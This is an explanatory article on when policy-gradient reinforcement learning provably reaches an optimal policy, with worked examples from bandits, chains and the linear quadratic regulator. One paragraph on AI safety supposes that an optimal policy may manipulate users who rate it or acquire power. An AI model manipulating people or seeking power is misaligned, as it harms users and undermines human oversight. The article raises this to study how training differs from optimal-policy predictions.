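# When policy-gradient training provably reaches an optimal policy, and what that implies for trained AI systems

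## What is a policy-gradient method, and what would it mean for one to reach an optimal policy?

Policy-gradient methods are algorithms for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes to collect more of it. The system's policy, which gives the probability of each action it might take, depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A policy-gradient method calculates or estimates how expected reward would change if each parameter moved slightly. It then adjusts all the parameters by a small step in the direction that raises expected reward, and repeats. The earliest such algorithm dates from 1992, and later versions train robots, game-playing programs and language models. These methods require only that the policy's probabilities vary smoothly with its parameters, so they suit neural networks.

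For about twenty-five years, researchers had almost no mathematical results showing whether many small improvements add up to the best possible behaviour.

### The decision problem

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $\mathcal S$, a set of actions $\mathcal A$, transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ for the next state, a reward $r(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a distribution $\rho$ over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so with $\gamma=0.9$ the effective horizon is about $1/(1-\gamma)=10$ steps. An MDP with a single state is a bandit, and its actions are called arms.

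A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected discounted sum of future rewards:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

$V^\pi(\rho)$ denotes the average of this over starting states, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ denotes the value of taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$ is how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. By a classical theorem of Bellman's, a single policy $\pi^*$ is best from every starting state, so we can call its value *the* optimal value $V^*$.

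Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, give an example with two states, left and right, and two actions, L and R, each of which leads to the state it names. The paper uses costs, but in terms of rewards, staying on the left earns 1 per step, staying on the right earns 2, and crossing in either direction earns 0. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, a policy that always plays L is worth $1/(1-0.9)=10$ from the left state and $0.9\times 10=9$ from the right. Always playing R is optimal and is worth 18 from the left and 20 from the right.

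Advantages depend on what the policy does afterwards. Suppose the system always plays L. If it instead plays R once from the left state, it earns nothing and moves to the right state, and the policy then takes it straight back. The total is $0.9\times 9=8.1$ against the usual 10, so the advantage is $-1.9$. R is part of the optimal policy, but its advantage here is negative because the current policy would not follow it with another R. From the right state, a single R earns 2 now and $0.9\times9$ later, for a total of 10.1 against the usual 9, so the advantage is $+1.1$.

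### The gradient and its estimate

Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the resulting policy. Changing $\theta$ changes the actions the system takes, and through them the states it later visits, so the gradient of $V^{\pi_\theta}(\rho)$ looks hard to compute. In 1999 Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, gave a short proof that no derivative of the state distribution is needed. Their result is the policy gradient theorem. For policies whose probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters, it reads

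$$\nabla_\theta V^{\pi_\theta}(\rho)=\sum_{s}\frac{d(s)}{1-\gamma}\sum_{a}\pi_\theta(a|s)\,A^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s),$$

where $d(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s)$ is the discounted share of time the policy spends in state $s$. In words: in each state, weighted by how often the policy visits it, make actions with positive advantage more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely.

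The proof starts from $V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)Q(s,a)$. Differentiating the product gives one term with $\nabla\pi$ and one with $\nabla Q$. Rewards and transitions do not depend on $\theta$, so $\nabla Q(s,a)$ is $\gamma$ times the average of $\nabla V$ at the next state. We can expand that $\nabla V$ in the same way, and each repetition multiplies the remaining $\nabla V$ term by another factor of $\gamma$, so it goes to zero. This leaves the sum of the $\nabla\pi\cdot Q$ terms, weighted by discounted visits to each state. Writing $\nabla\pi$ as $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ turns the sum over actions into an average over the actions the policy takes. Replacing $Q$ by $A$ does not change the result, because the two differ by $V(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state and cancels because the action probabilities always sum to one.

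Computing this exact gradient requires the transition probabilities, the rewards and a sum over every state. In practice engineers run the policy and estimate. The original estimator is REINFORCE, from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. In its now standard form it is

$$\hat g=\sum_t\gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,(G_t-b),$$

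where $G_t$ is the discounted reward collected from step $t$ onwards and $b$ is a baseline that does not depend on the action. If what followed an action beat the baseline, that action becomes more likely; if it fell short, less likely. (Williams's own version for multi-step episodes credited every action with the whole episode's reward, including reward that came before it.) Williams proved that the average update points uphill. With one common learning rate, it is proportional to the true gradient.

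Steps that are right on average don't guarantee that training reaches the best policy. For a simple two-action member of the family, Williams observed that the expected step always favours the better action, yet there is always some probability that training settles permanently on the worse one. Williams compared this to a biased random walk between two absorbing barriers, where the drift is towards one end but some walks finish at the other. Theorists therefore often begin with exact gradients, so that any failure must come from the objective or the algorithm and not from unlucky samples. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (Cen and Chi, 2023) makes that assumption throughout.

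### Three ways of writing a policy

The answer also depends on how the parameters encode the policy. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) study three such encodings in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*.

The direct parametrization uses the action probabilities themselves as the parameters, $\pi_\theta(a|s)=\theta_{s,a}$. A gradient step can make some of them negative or make their sum differ from one, so the algorithm projects them back to the nearest valid probabilities after each step.

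A tabular softmax policy has one free parameter, a logit, for each state and action, and converts logits into probabilities by

$$\pi_\theta(a|s)=e^{\theta_{s,a}}\Big/\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}e^{\theta_{s,b}}.$$

Softmax needs no projection, since any real numbers can serve as logits. But every action keeps a positive probability as long as the logits are finite, so softmax can only approach an optimal policy that always takes the same action in a given state, as the logits diverge. For direct probabilities, the derivative with respect to $\theta_{s,a}$ is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}d(s)\,Q(s,a)$. For softmax it is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}d(s)\,\pi(a|s)\,A(s,a)$, and the extra factor $\pi(a|s)$ makes the derivative small for a good action that the policy rarely takes.

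Both of these need a separate entry for every state and action, which is impractical when the states are camera images or passages of text. Practical policies share parameters, so one parameter affects behaviour in many states. A log-linear policy is a softmax whose logits are linear functions of fixed features of the state and action; a neural policy computes the logits with a neural network. The class of policies these parameters can express may not include an optimal one. In that case, as Agarwal and colleagues note, training can at best match the best policy in the class.

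### Expected reward is not concave

A function is concave if its graph never dips below the line segment joining any two of its points. When gradient ascent is used to maximise a concave function, any point with zero gradient is a global maximum, and textbook theorems bound the number of steps. Expected reward is not concave, even for the two tabular parametrizations.

Agarwal and colleagues show this with an MDP in which the system earns a reward $r$ only if it makes the right choice in two successive states. Ignoring discounting, the value is the product of the two probabilities, times $r$. If both are $3/4$ the value is $\tfrac{9}{16}r$, and if both are $1/4$ it is $\tfrac1{16}r$. Halfway between these policies, both probabilities are $1/2$ and the value is $\tfrac14 r$, below the $\tfrac5{16}r$ that concavity would require. Averaging the softmax logits instead of the probabilities gives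 the same numbers. Concavity fails here because the payoff of one choice depends on the other.

Losing concavity means losing a proof, which is not the same as losing the result. In this MDP a higher probability of either right choice always helps, so gradient ascent still climbs towards the best policy. In Bhandari and Russo's two-state problem it can fail. They restrict the policy to a single parameter, the probability $\theta$ of playing R in *both* states. With the rewards above, the value from the left state is

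$$V(\theta)=10-19\,\theta+27\,\theta^2,$$

a U-shaped curve with its lowest point near $\theta=0.35$. A run that starts at $\theta=0.2$ slides down to $\theta=0$ and a value of 10, though $\theta=1$ is available and worth 18. The slope at $\theta=0$ is $-19$, exactly what the policy gradient theorem gives: the advantage of $-1.9$ for crossing, times $1/(1-\gamma)=10$. Starting some episodes on the right does not help, because the single parameter cannot make R more likely there without making it more likely on the left as well. Separate probabilities for the two states would remove the trap, provided some episodes start on the right. The advantage of $+1.1$ would first teach the system to stay on the right, and crossing would then become worthwhile.

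### Four meanings of "converges"

A theorem that a policy-gradient method converges may be making any of these claims:

1. The gradient tends to zero, $\|\nabla V(\theta_t)\|\to0$, so training approaches a stationary point, whether or not the policy there is good.
2. The value tends to the best that the chosen class of policies can achieve, $\max_\theta V^{\pi_\theta}(\rho)$.
3. The value tends to the best that any policy can achieve, $V^*(\rho)$. This is global convergence.
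4. The value comes within $\varepsilon$ of $V^*(\rho)$ after a stated number of steps, with an explicit formula for that number.

The trapped run shows that approaching a stationary point does not guarantee a near-optimal policy. If we rewrite its parameter as a softmax logit, the logit drifts towards minus infinity and the gradient shrinks to zero, as claimed, but the policy's value levels off at a little over half the optimal value. With $\theta$ itself as the parameter, the slope stays at $-19$, but $\theta$ cannot go below zero, so the run still ends at a stationary point, which in a constrained problem is one from which no permitted small move brings a first-order improvement. The class contains an optimal policy, so having a rich enough class does not guarantee that training finds its best member. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the gradient is also exactly zero, however bad the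 policy is, if only a few states carry reward and the policy never visits them.

A policy-gradient method can be guaranteed to reach the optimum eventually and still take too long to be usable. Cen and Chi present a theorem that gradient ascent on a tabular softmax policy converges to the optimal value, given exact gradients and a small enough step size. They also present a theorem by Li and colleagues that, on some MDPs, the same algorithm needs a number of steps that grows faster than exponentially in $1/(1-\gamma)$ to get within 0.15 of optimal.

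Before 2018, the usual guarantee was stationarity, meaning that the gradient tends to zero. Williams had no convergence theorem and relied on simulations. Sutton and colleagues proved stationarity when rewards and certain second derivatives are bounded and the step sizes shrink slowly enough. They called the end point "locally optimal", but a zero gradient does not by itself rule out a saddle point. Bhandari and Russo surveyed the literature and found almost nothing on how good the stationary points were. One of the few exceptions was a 2008 method by Kunnumkal and Topaloglu for setting stock levels in inventory control.

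*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fazel, Ge and colleagues, 2018) was the turning point. In the linear quadratic regulator, the most basic problem in continuous control, the goal is to steer a linear system while keeping a quadratic cost low. Engineers have long solved it through a matrix equation, but nobody had shown that gradient descent would find the same answer, even with exact gradients and unlimited time. Convergence was not obvious, because averaging two controllers with finite cost can produce one with infinite cost. The paper proved global convergence in a polynomial number of steps from any starting controller that keeps the system stable. The proof relies on gradient domination, an inequality under which a small gradient implies a nearly optimal value.

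When a problem lacks such structure, theorists still fall back on proving convergence to a stationary point. *Markov Decision Processes of the Third Kind* (2026), which applies policy gradients to learning distributions, calls a stationary point the best one can hope for in its highly non-convex problem. *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* (2026) notes that global convergence results need additional assumptions. A common one is that moving the parameters in any direction changes the action probabilities by some minimum amount. According to *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026), the theory is even less developed for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used variant that limits how far each update moves the action probabilities.

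These distinctions matter for AI safety because many safety arguments concern optimal policies. If users' ratings determine the reward, the best policy may include manipulating the users, and if more resources help with almost any objective, the best policy may include acquiring power. Such optimal-policy incentive analysis predicts behaviour from what would maximise the training objective, but training produces whatever policy the gradient reaches, which may be a different one. In the two-state problem, the analysis predicts a system that crosses to the right and stays there, but the one-parameter policy trained from $\theta=0.2$ settles on the left.

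## Why can gradient ascent find the best policy when the objective is not concave?

When the left-right system has separate probabilities for its two states and some episodes start on the right, it has no trap, but its value is still not a concave function of those probabilities. Gradient domination takes the place of concavity, ensuring that the value is nearly optimal wherever the gradient is small. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for every finite MDP under the direct parametrization, as long as training episodes can start in every state that an optimal policy visits. Their short proof uses an identity that Kakade and Langford published in 2002.

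### The performance difference lemma

For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ and any starting state $s_0$,

$$V^{\pi}(s_0)-V^{\pi'}(s_0)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi}_{s_0}(s)\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,A^{\pi'}(s,a),$$

where $d$ is the discounted share of visits as before, now marked with the policy and the starting state. The visits on the right-hand side are those of $\pi$, while the advantages are those of $\pi'$.

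To see why it holds, run $\pi$ and collect rewards $r_0,r_1,\dots$ along the states $s_0,s_1,\dots$. Then

$$\sum_t\gamma^t r_t-V^{\pi'}(s_0)=\sum_t\gamma^t\big[r_t+\gamma V^{\pi'}(s_{t+1})-V^{\pi'}(s_t)\big],$$

because each $\gamma^{t+1}V^{\pi'}(s_{t+1})$ added at one step cancels against the term subtracted at the next, and only $-V^{\pi'}(s_0)$ survives. Given the state and action at step $t$, the bracket averages to $A^{\pi'}(s_t,a_t)$. Averaging over runs gives the lemma.

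We can check this in the left-right system. Let $\pi$ always play R and $\pi'$ always play L, starting from the left. Relative to always playing L, the first R, which crosses to the right state, has an advantage of $-1.9$, and each later R has an advantage of $+1.1$. The discounted weights of the later steps add up to 9, so the total is $-1.9+9\times1.1=8$, which equals the difference between the two policies' values, $18-10$.

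### From the lemma to gradient domination

Let $\pi$ be the current policy and $\pi^*$ an optimal one. Suppose training starts its episodes from a distribution $\mu$, while we judge the result from a possibly different distribution $\rho$. The lemma gives

$$V^*(\rho)-V^\pi(\rho)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi^*}_\rho(s)\sum_a\pi^*(a|s)A^\pi(s,a)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi^*}_\rho(s)\max_a A^\pi(s,a).$$

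This bounds the shortfall by the best advantages now available, but it weights them by the optimal policy's visits, and the gradient weights states by the current policy's visits. To swap the weights, multiply and divide each term by $d^\pi_\mu(s)$ and pull out the largest ratio. This is legitimate because the largest advantage in a state is never negative (the policy's average advantage there is zero). The shortfall is then at most

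$$\Big(\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^*}_\rho(s)}{d^\pi_\mu(s)}\Big)\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\pi_\mu(s)\max_a A^\pi(s,a).$$

The sum that remains is a property of the gradient. Since the derivative for direct probabilities is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}d^\pi_\mu(s)Q^\pi(s,a)$, moving from $\pi$ towards another policy $\bar\pi$ changes the value, to first order, by

$$(\bar\pi-\pi)^\top\nabla V^\pi(\mu)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\pi_\mu(s)\sum_a\bar\pi(a|s)A^\pi(s,a).$$

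The best choice of $\bar\pi$ takes the action with the largest advantage in every state, which reproduces the sum exactly. Finally, $d^\pi_\mu(s)\ge(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$, since the starting step alone contributes that much. Putting the pieces together,

$$V^*(\rho)-V^\pi(\rho)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\Big\|\frac{d^{\pi^*}_\rho}{\mu}\Big\|_\infty\,\max_{\bar\pi}\,(\bar\pi-\pi)^\top\nabla V^\pi(\mu).$$

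The middle factor is the distribution mismatch coefficient, the largest ratio between how often an optimal policy visits a state and how often training starts there. At a stationary point the last factor is zero, so the policy is optimal if the coefficient is finite.

If half the episodes start in each state of the left-right system, the policy that always plays L spends 5% of its discounted time on the right. R has an advantage of 1.1 there, so the largest first-order gain is $10\times0.05\times1.1=0.55$. Starting from the left, an optimal policy spends 90% of its discounted time on the right, which makes the coefficient $0.9/0.5=1.8$. The inequality therefore bounds the shortfall by $10\times1.8\times0.55=9.9$, and the true shortfall is 8. If only 1% of episodes start on the right, the coefficient rises to 90 and the largest first-order gain drops to 0.011, fifty times smaller, although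 the shortfall is still 8.

The inequality holds for every $\rho$, so an engineer who cares about a single starting state may do better by training from a broad mixture of starting states.

### How many steps projected gradient ascent needs

Projected gradient ascent is the step-and-project method for direct probabilities. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of $(1-\gamma)^3/(2\gamma|\mathcal A|)$, Agarwal and colleagues prove that at least one of the first $T$ policies is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal once

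$$T>\frac{64\,\gamma\,|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\varepsilon^2}\,\Big\|\frac{d^{\pi^*}_\rho}{\mu}\Big\|_\infty^2.$$

The proof combines gradient domination with the textbook fact that, for a smooth function, the smallest gradient met in $T$ steps shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. The number of steps therefore grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the permitted error quadruples it. The mismatch coefficient is also squared, because it multiplies the gradient in the inequality. The number of states $|\mathcal S|$ appears because two policies can be further apart when there are more states in which they can differ. The number of actions and three of the six powers of $1/(1-\gamma)$ come from how sharply the gradient can change, which limits the safe step size. Another power comes from the largest possible shortfall at the start, and the last two come from squaring the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$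 in gradient domination. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by roughly a million.

The theorem's guarantee applies to the best policy reached during training, not necessarily the last one, so someone has to evaluate the policies and keep the best.

These worst-case figures can be very loose. For the left-right system, with rewards halved to fit the range, starts split evenly and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives about 75 billion steps, but working through the updates from the policy that always plays L shows that fewer than 20,000 are enough. The theorem is more useful for showing which quantities the bound depends on than for the number it gives. Every factor is polynomial, and only the mismatch coefficient can be infinite.

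### Why policy iteration explains the missing traps

The derivation above relies on a separate probability for every state and action. Bhandari and Russo give a more general explanation, based on policy iteration, a classical planning algorithm. Policy iteration computes $Q^\pi$ for the current policy, switches in every state to the action with the highest $Q^\pi$, and repeats. Each round solves a one-period problem: choose the present action well, assuming that the old policy will choose all later ones. Averaged over the states that $\pi$ visits, the one-period objective for a candidate policy $\pi'$ is

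$$B(\pi'\,|\,\pi)=\sum_s d^\pi(s)\sum_a\pi'(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

The policy gradient theorem implies that the gradient of the long-run value at $\pi$ is proportional to the gradient of $B(\pi'|\pi)$ at $\pi'=\pi$, with the visits and the $Q$-values held fixed. So a stationary point of the difficult long-run problem is also a stationary point of an easy one-period problem.

Bhandari and Russo then add two conditions. First, the one-period objective has no suboptimal stationary points, so a stationary policy is already the best in its class for the one-period problem. Second, the class is closed under policy improvement, meaning that applying the policy iteration update to any policy in the class gives another policy in the class. The best one-period policy in the class is then the best one-period policy of all. Policy iteration therefore cannot improve on a stationary policy, and only optimal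 policies have that property. The argument also requires differentiability, and training starts that cover every state an optimal policy visits.

Tabular policies meet both conditions because their one-period objective is linear in the action probabilities and the class contains every policy. The one-parameter version of the left-right system fails the closure condition, even though its policy class contains an optimal policy. From the policy that always plays L, policy iteration would choose L on the left and R on the right, but a single shared probability cannot represent that policy.

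A policy class can be closed without containing every policy. In optimal stopping, for example, a seller receives a stream of offers and must decide which to accept. A threshold policy accepts any offer above a cut-off that depends on market conditions. Applying a policy iteration update to a threshold policy gives a policy that accepts any offer above the expected value of waiting. This is also a threshold policy, so the class is closed and has no bad stationary points.

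For problems with a fixed number of periods, Bhandari and Russo replace closure with the weaker requirement that the policy class contains an optimal policy, provided each period has its own parameters and training can start in any period. Their proof works backwards from the last period, where decisions must be optimal at any stationary point. That makes the second-to-last period a simple problem, and the same argument repeats back to the first. The result covers the inventory problem that Kunnumkal and Topaloglu had solved with a more intricate argument. If a class is only approximately closed, the theory still bounds how far a stationary point can fall short of optimal, in proportion to the class's error in approximating policy iteration updates.

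Gradient domination also carries over from the one-period objective to the long-run value, with a constant that worsens as coverage gets poorer. If the one-period cost is strongly convex, a stronger form holds, and in the standard unconstrained setting the error then shrinks by a fixed percentage at each step.

### The linear quadratic regulator

The success Fazel and colleagues reported in 2018 fits this pattern, even though the problem has infinitely many states and actions. The state $s_t$ and action $a_t$ are vectors, the next state is $s_{t+1}=As_t+Ba_t$, and the cost of each step is quadratic in $s_t$ and $a_t$. A linear policy sets $a_t=\theta s_t$ for some matrix $\theta$, and some linear policy is optimal.

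Under a linear policy with finite cost, the total future cost is a quadratic function of the current state. Policy iteration then minimises a quadratic function of the action, and the minimiser is again linear in the state, so the class of linear policies is closed under policy iteration. The one-period cost is also a convex quadratic in $\theta$, so any stationary point of it is a global minimum. Bhandari and Russo then show that moving in a straight line from any suboptimal policy with finite cost towards its policy iteration update lowers the cost to first order, so no such policy can be stationary. Fazel and colleagues had obtained their result by manipulating closed-form expressions that exist only for linear systems.

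The guarantee requires a stabilising initial policy, meaning one whose total cost is finite. Take the one-dimensional system $s_{t+1}=1.5\,s_t+a_t$ without discounting. If the controller does nothing, the state grows by half at every step and the cost is infinite. The cost is finite only when $\theta$ is between $-2.5$ and $-0.5$, and outside that interval it has no gradient. Inside the interval, small enough gradient steps always lower the cost, and because the cost grows without limit towards the edges, these steps never take $\theta$ outside it.

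Coverage is easier to achieve here than with a table of states. The starting states only have to vary in every direction of the state space, because a quadratic function's values along enough directions determine it everywhere.

The result weakens when the controller cannot observe the whole state. In output feedback, it receives only $y_t=Cs_t$, which might give the position of a cart but not its speed. The policy iteration update depends on the full state, so a controller acting on $y_t$ usually cannot carry it out, and closure fails. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* that this setting generally lacks gradient domination. The stabilising controllers may also form several disconnected regions, and small steps can then stay within a region that does not contain the best controller. Earlier analyses of the setting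 guarantee only convergence to a stationary point, and they too assume that training starts from a stabilising controller.

Zhang and colleagues aim only to find any stabilising controller. Their algorithm starts with a discount factor so low that the do-nothing policy has finite discounted cost. It follows estimated gradients until the estimate is small, raises the discount factor slightly, and repeats. They prove that the final controller stabilises the original system. Stationarity is enough for this, but it doesn't limit how far the controller's cost can exceed that of the best one.

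### When training does not reach the important states

All of these guarantees assume coverage, and simple examples show how training can fail without it. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) builds an MDP out of separate bandits, so the system always stays in the state where it starts. If no training episode starts in one of the states, the gradient for that state's parameters is exactly zero, whatever their values. Suppose that in this state the system initially chooses with equal probability between an arm with reward 1 and an arm with reward 0. Training never changes those probabilities, so its expected reward there stays at half the maximum. The value averaged over the training starts can still approach its maximum, so the fault can't be detected from the training objective.

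Agarwal and colleagues proved that softmax training converges to an optimal policy when every state has a positive starting probability, and asked whether this was necessary. This example shows that the condition cannot simply be dropped. Mei and colleagues left the question open for unichain MDPs, where under any policy the system ends up in a single recurring set of states.

Nothing could have helped a system that cannot get from one bandit to another, but training can also fail when the system can reach the better states. Bhandari and Russo describe a row of states in which every episode starts at the left end. In terms of rewards, the left end gives 1 per step, the right end gives 2, and the states between give nothing. If future rewards count enough, the best policy is to move right. A policy that always moves left never leaves the first state, so the gradient for all the other states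 is zero. In the first state, a single step right only loses reward, because the policy then moves straight back. The policy is therefore a stationary point, even though each state has its own probability and the class is closed.

One might hope that a policy with some randomness would escape, since it has a positive chance of visiting every state. Agarwal and colleagues show how little that can be worth. Their chain has $H+2$ states in a row and a discount factor of $H/(H+1)$, which makes the effective horizon about as long as the chain. In each of the $H$ interior states, one action moves right and three move left. Only the last state pays, at 1 per step for ever, and every episode starts at the other end. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability but moves right less than a quarter of the time in each state. Then

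$$\|\nabla V^\pi(s_0)\|\le\Big(\frac13\Big)^{H/4}\qquad\text{and}\qquad V^*(s_0)-V^\pi(s_0)\ge\frac{H+1}{8}-\frac{(H+1)^2}{3^H}.$$

With $H=600$, the gradient norm is below $10^{-71}$, but the policy's value is at least 75 below the optimum. The actual gap is closer to 220, roughly the value of walking straight to the end.

The gradient is tiny because the random walk drifts away from the end of the chain. When the odds are three to one against moving right, each additional state cuts the chance of reaching the end before falling back to the start by about a factor of three. The gradient correctly points towards moving right more often, but ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding $10^{-71}$ to a probability of 0.2 gives 0.2. On a longer chain, with $H=1{,}000$, the corresponding bound also covers the second derivatives, so the curvature is too small to help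 algorithms that use it to escape from saddle points.

This is consistent with the convergence theorem, because the mismatch coefficient is infinite when all the starts are at one end. Spreading the starts evenly over the 602 states lowers it to about 221. The theorem then gives a finite number of steps, although that number still exceeds $10^{26}$ for an error of 1. Evenly spread starts keep the coefficient at or below the number of states, which helps for a short chain but very little when the states are camera images, because there are so many possible images. Lowering the coefficient further requires some idea of which states an optimal policy visits. Bhandari and Russo observe that many applied papers implicitly rely on a diverse set of starting states, often by resetting the system by hand or in a simulator.

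Agarwal and colleagues point out that algorithms designed for exploration, such as the $E^3$ of Kearns and Singh and the R-MAX of Brafman and Tennenholtz, solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length. R-MAX counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and plans as if every action with too few tries led to the highest possible reward. In the chain, such a plan leads to the nearest untried action. Once R-MAX has found which action moves right from the first few states, it goes directly to the edge of what it has explored and tries the actions there. If we tell it that moves are deterministic, one try of each action is enough. A wrong try moves it back one state and returning takes one more step, so it can map 600 interior states in at most about 4,200 steps.

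The policy-gradient update depends only on how much expected reward changes when the action probabilities change slightly, not on what the system has yet to try. In the chain, changing the probabilities in a state near the start barely changes expected reward unless the policy also moves right in the hundreds of states that follow.

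## How long does softmax policy gradient take, even with perfect gradients?

Most practical systems use softmax because it needs no projection step. But softmax can make training extremely slow, even when episodes can start in any state and every gradient is exact.

With softmax, the gradient can be small even when an action has a large advantage, because each logit's derivative is also multiplied by the action's own probability. Direct probabilities with good coverage rule this out. Suppose the left-right system plays R on the right with a probability of one in a million. R still has an advantage of about 1.1 there, but the extra factor makes the derivative a million times smaller. Policy gradient therefore changes an almost deterministic policy very slowly, no matter how bad the policy is.

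### Convergence without a time limit

Agarwal and colleagues proved that softmax training with exact gradients makes the value of every state converge to its optimum as the number of steps goes to infinity, whatever the initial logits. Their theorem also assumes a positive probability of starting in every state and a step size of at most $(1-\gamma)^3/8$.

The proof is by contradiction. With steps this small, no state's value falls. Values are bounded, so every $V(s)$ and $Q(s,a)$ converges. If no action's limiting $Q$ exceeds its state's limiting value, policy iteration cannot improve on the limit, so the limit is optimal. Suppose instead that in some state an action $a_+$ has a limiting $Q$ above the state's limiting value.

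The gradient tends to zero but the advantage of $a_+$ does not, so the probability of $a_+$ must tend to zero. Yet its logit keeps rising from some point on, because its advantage stays positive. Its probability can therefore vanish only if other logits grow without limit. Those logits must belong to actions whose limiting $Q$ equals the state's value, since only such actions keep any probability in the long run. Among these actions, the leaders are those that stay more likely than $a_+$ forever. The sum of their logits must go to infinity.

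Within a state, however, the advantages weighted by their probabilities always sum to zero. The term for $a_+$ is positive, and the terms for the other actions outside the leaders are either positive or become negligible next to it. So the leaders' terms must eventually sum to less than zero. Up to a positive factor, those terms are the derivatives with respect to the leaders' logits, so the sum of these logits eventually falls and cannot go to infinity.

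The argument does not show how long softmax policy gradient takes to converge. Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that the time is exponential in quantities such as the number of states.

### A rate with a hidden constant

Mei and colleagues supplied the first rate. The main idea is already visible in a bandit with $K$ arms and rewards between 0 and 1. If $\bar r$ is the policy's mean reward, each step changes the logits by

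$$\theta(a)\leftarrow\theta(a)+\eta\,\pi(a)\,\big(r(a)-\bar r\big).$$

Let $a^*$ be the best arm and $\delta=r(a^*)-\bar r$ the shortfall. The gradient's entry for $a^*$ is $\pi(a^*)\,\delta$, and a vector is at least as long as any of its entries, so

$$\|\nabla_\theta\,\bar r\,\|\ge\pi(a^*)\,\delta.$$

This is the non-uniform Łojasiewicz inequality, a form of gradient domination whose coefficient, the current probability of the best arm, changes during training. Mei and colleagues show that the coefficient must depend on this probability. For example, with rewards of 5, 4 and 4 and probabilities of $2\epsilon$, $\tfrac12-2\epsilon$ and $\tfrac12$, the shortfall is close to 1 when $\epsilon$ is small, but the gradient's norm is at most $3\epsilon$.

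The rate follows in a few lines. The mean reward is smooth enough that a step of size $\eta=2/5$ raises it by at least a fifth of the squared gradient. If $\pi(a^*)$ never drops below some number $c$, each step cuts the shortfall by at least $c^2\delta^2/5$. Then $1/\delta$ grows by at least $c^2/5$ per step, which gives

$$\delta_t\le\frac{5}{c^2\,t}.$$

The constant $c$ is the lowest probability the best arm ever has during training. It is positive because that probability is never zero and, by the asymptotic theorem, tends to one. If training starts from equal probabilities, the best arm's probability never drops below $1/K$, and the bound becomes $5K^2/t$.

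The same $1/t$ rate holds for MDPs in which every state has a positive starting probability. Halving the permitted error therefore doubles the bound on the number of steps, whereas for direct probabilities it quadruples the bound. The bound also depends on $c$, the lowest probability that the policy ever gives an optimal action in any state. Since $c$ depends on the path training takes, in general nobody can calculate it beforehand.

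Mei and colleagues also prove that plain softmax training cannot converge faster than $1/t$. For any step size up to 1 and large enough $t$, the shortfall in a bandit is at least $\Delta^2/(6t)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two highest rewards. A similar lower bound holds for every MDP. Progress slows because the derivatives shrink along with the shortfall as the policy concentrates on the best arm. Late in training, reaching a shortfall of 0.001 takes about ten times as many steps as reaching 0.01.

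### How a good second choice delays the best one

A three-armed bandit shows the effect of $c$. Mei and colleagues set the rewards to 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and the step size to 2/5, and compared two starting policies. Both choose the arm with reward 0.1 with probability 0.94, and they differ only in how they divide the remaining 0.06 between the other two arms. The table shows the first update from each.

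| Arm's reward | Good start: probability | Good start: change in logit | Bad start: probability | Bad start: change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.05 | +0.0169 | 0.01 | +0.0034 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | +0.0030 | 0.05 | +0.0150 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | −0.0199 | 0.94 | −0.0184 |

From the bad start, the mean reward is $0.01\times1.0+0.05\times0.9+0.94\times0.1=0.149$. The best arm therefore has a slightly larger advantage (0.851) than the 0.9 arm (0.751). But each logit moves by the step size times the arm's probability times its advantage, so the best arm's logit rises by $0.4\times0.01\times0.851=0.0034$ and the 0.9 arm's by $0.4\times0.05\times0.751=0.0150$. The 0.9 arm's logit rises more than four times as much because the policy already chooses that arm more often, and the resulting increase in its probability makes its next step larger still.

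The policy is close to optimal after 100 steps from the good start, but from the bad start it needs more than 7,000 to move away from the 0.9 arm. Working through the updates from the bad start shows that after about 40 steps, the 0.9 arm has roughly half the probability and the best arm has 3%. The mean reward reaches about 0.89 within 200 steps and then hardly changes for thousands, so an engineer watching it could easily conclude that training had finished. Meanwhile, the best arm's probability falls to a low of about 0.4% after some 2,000 steps.

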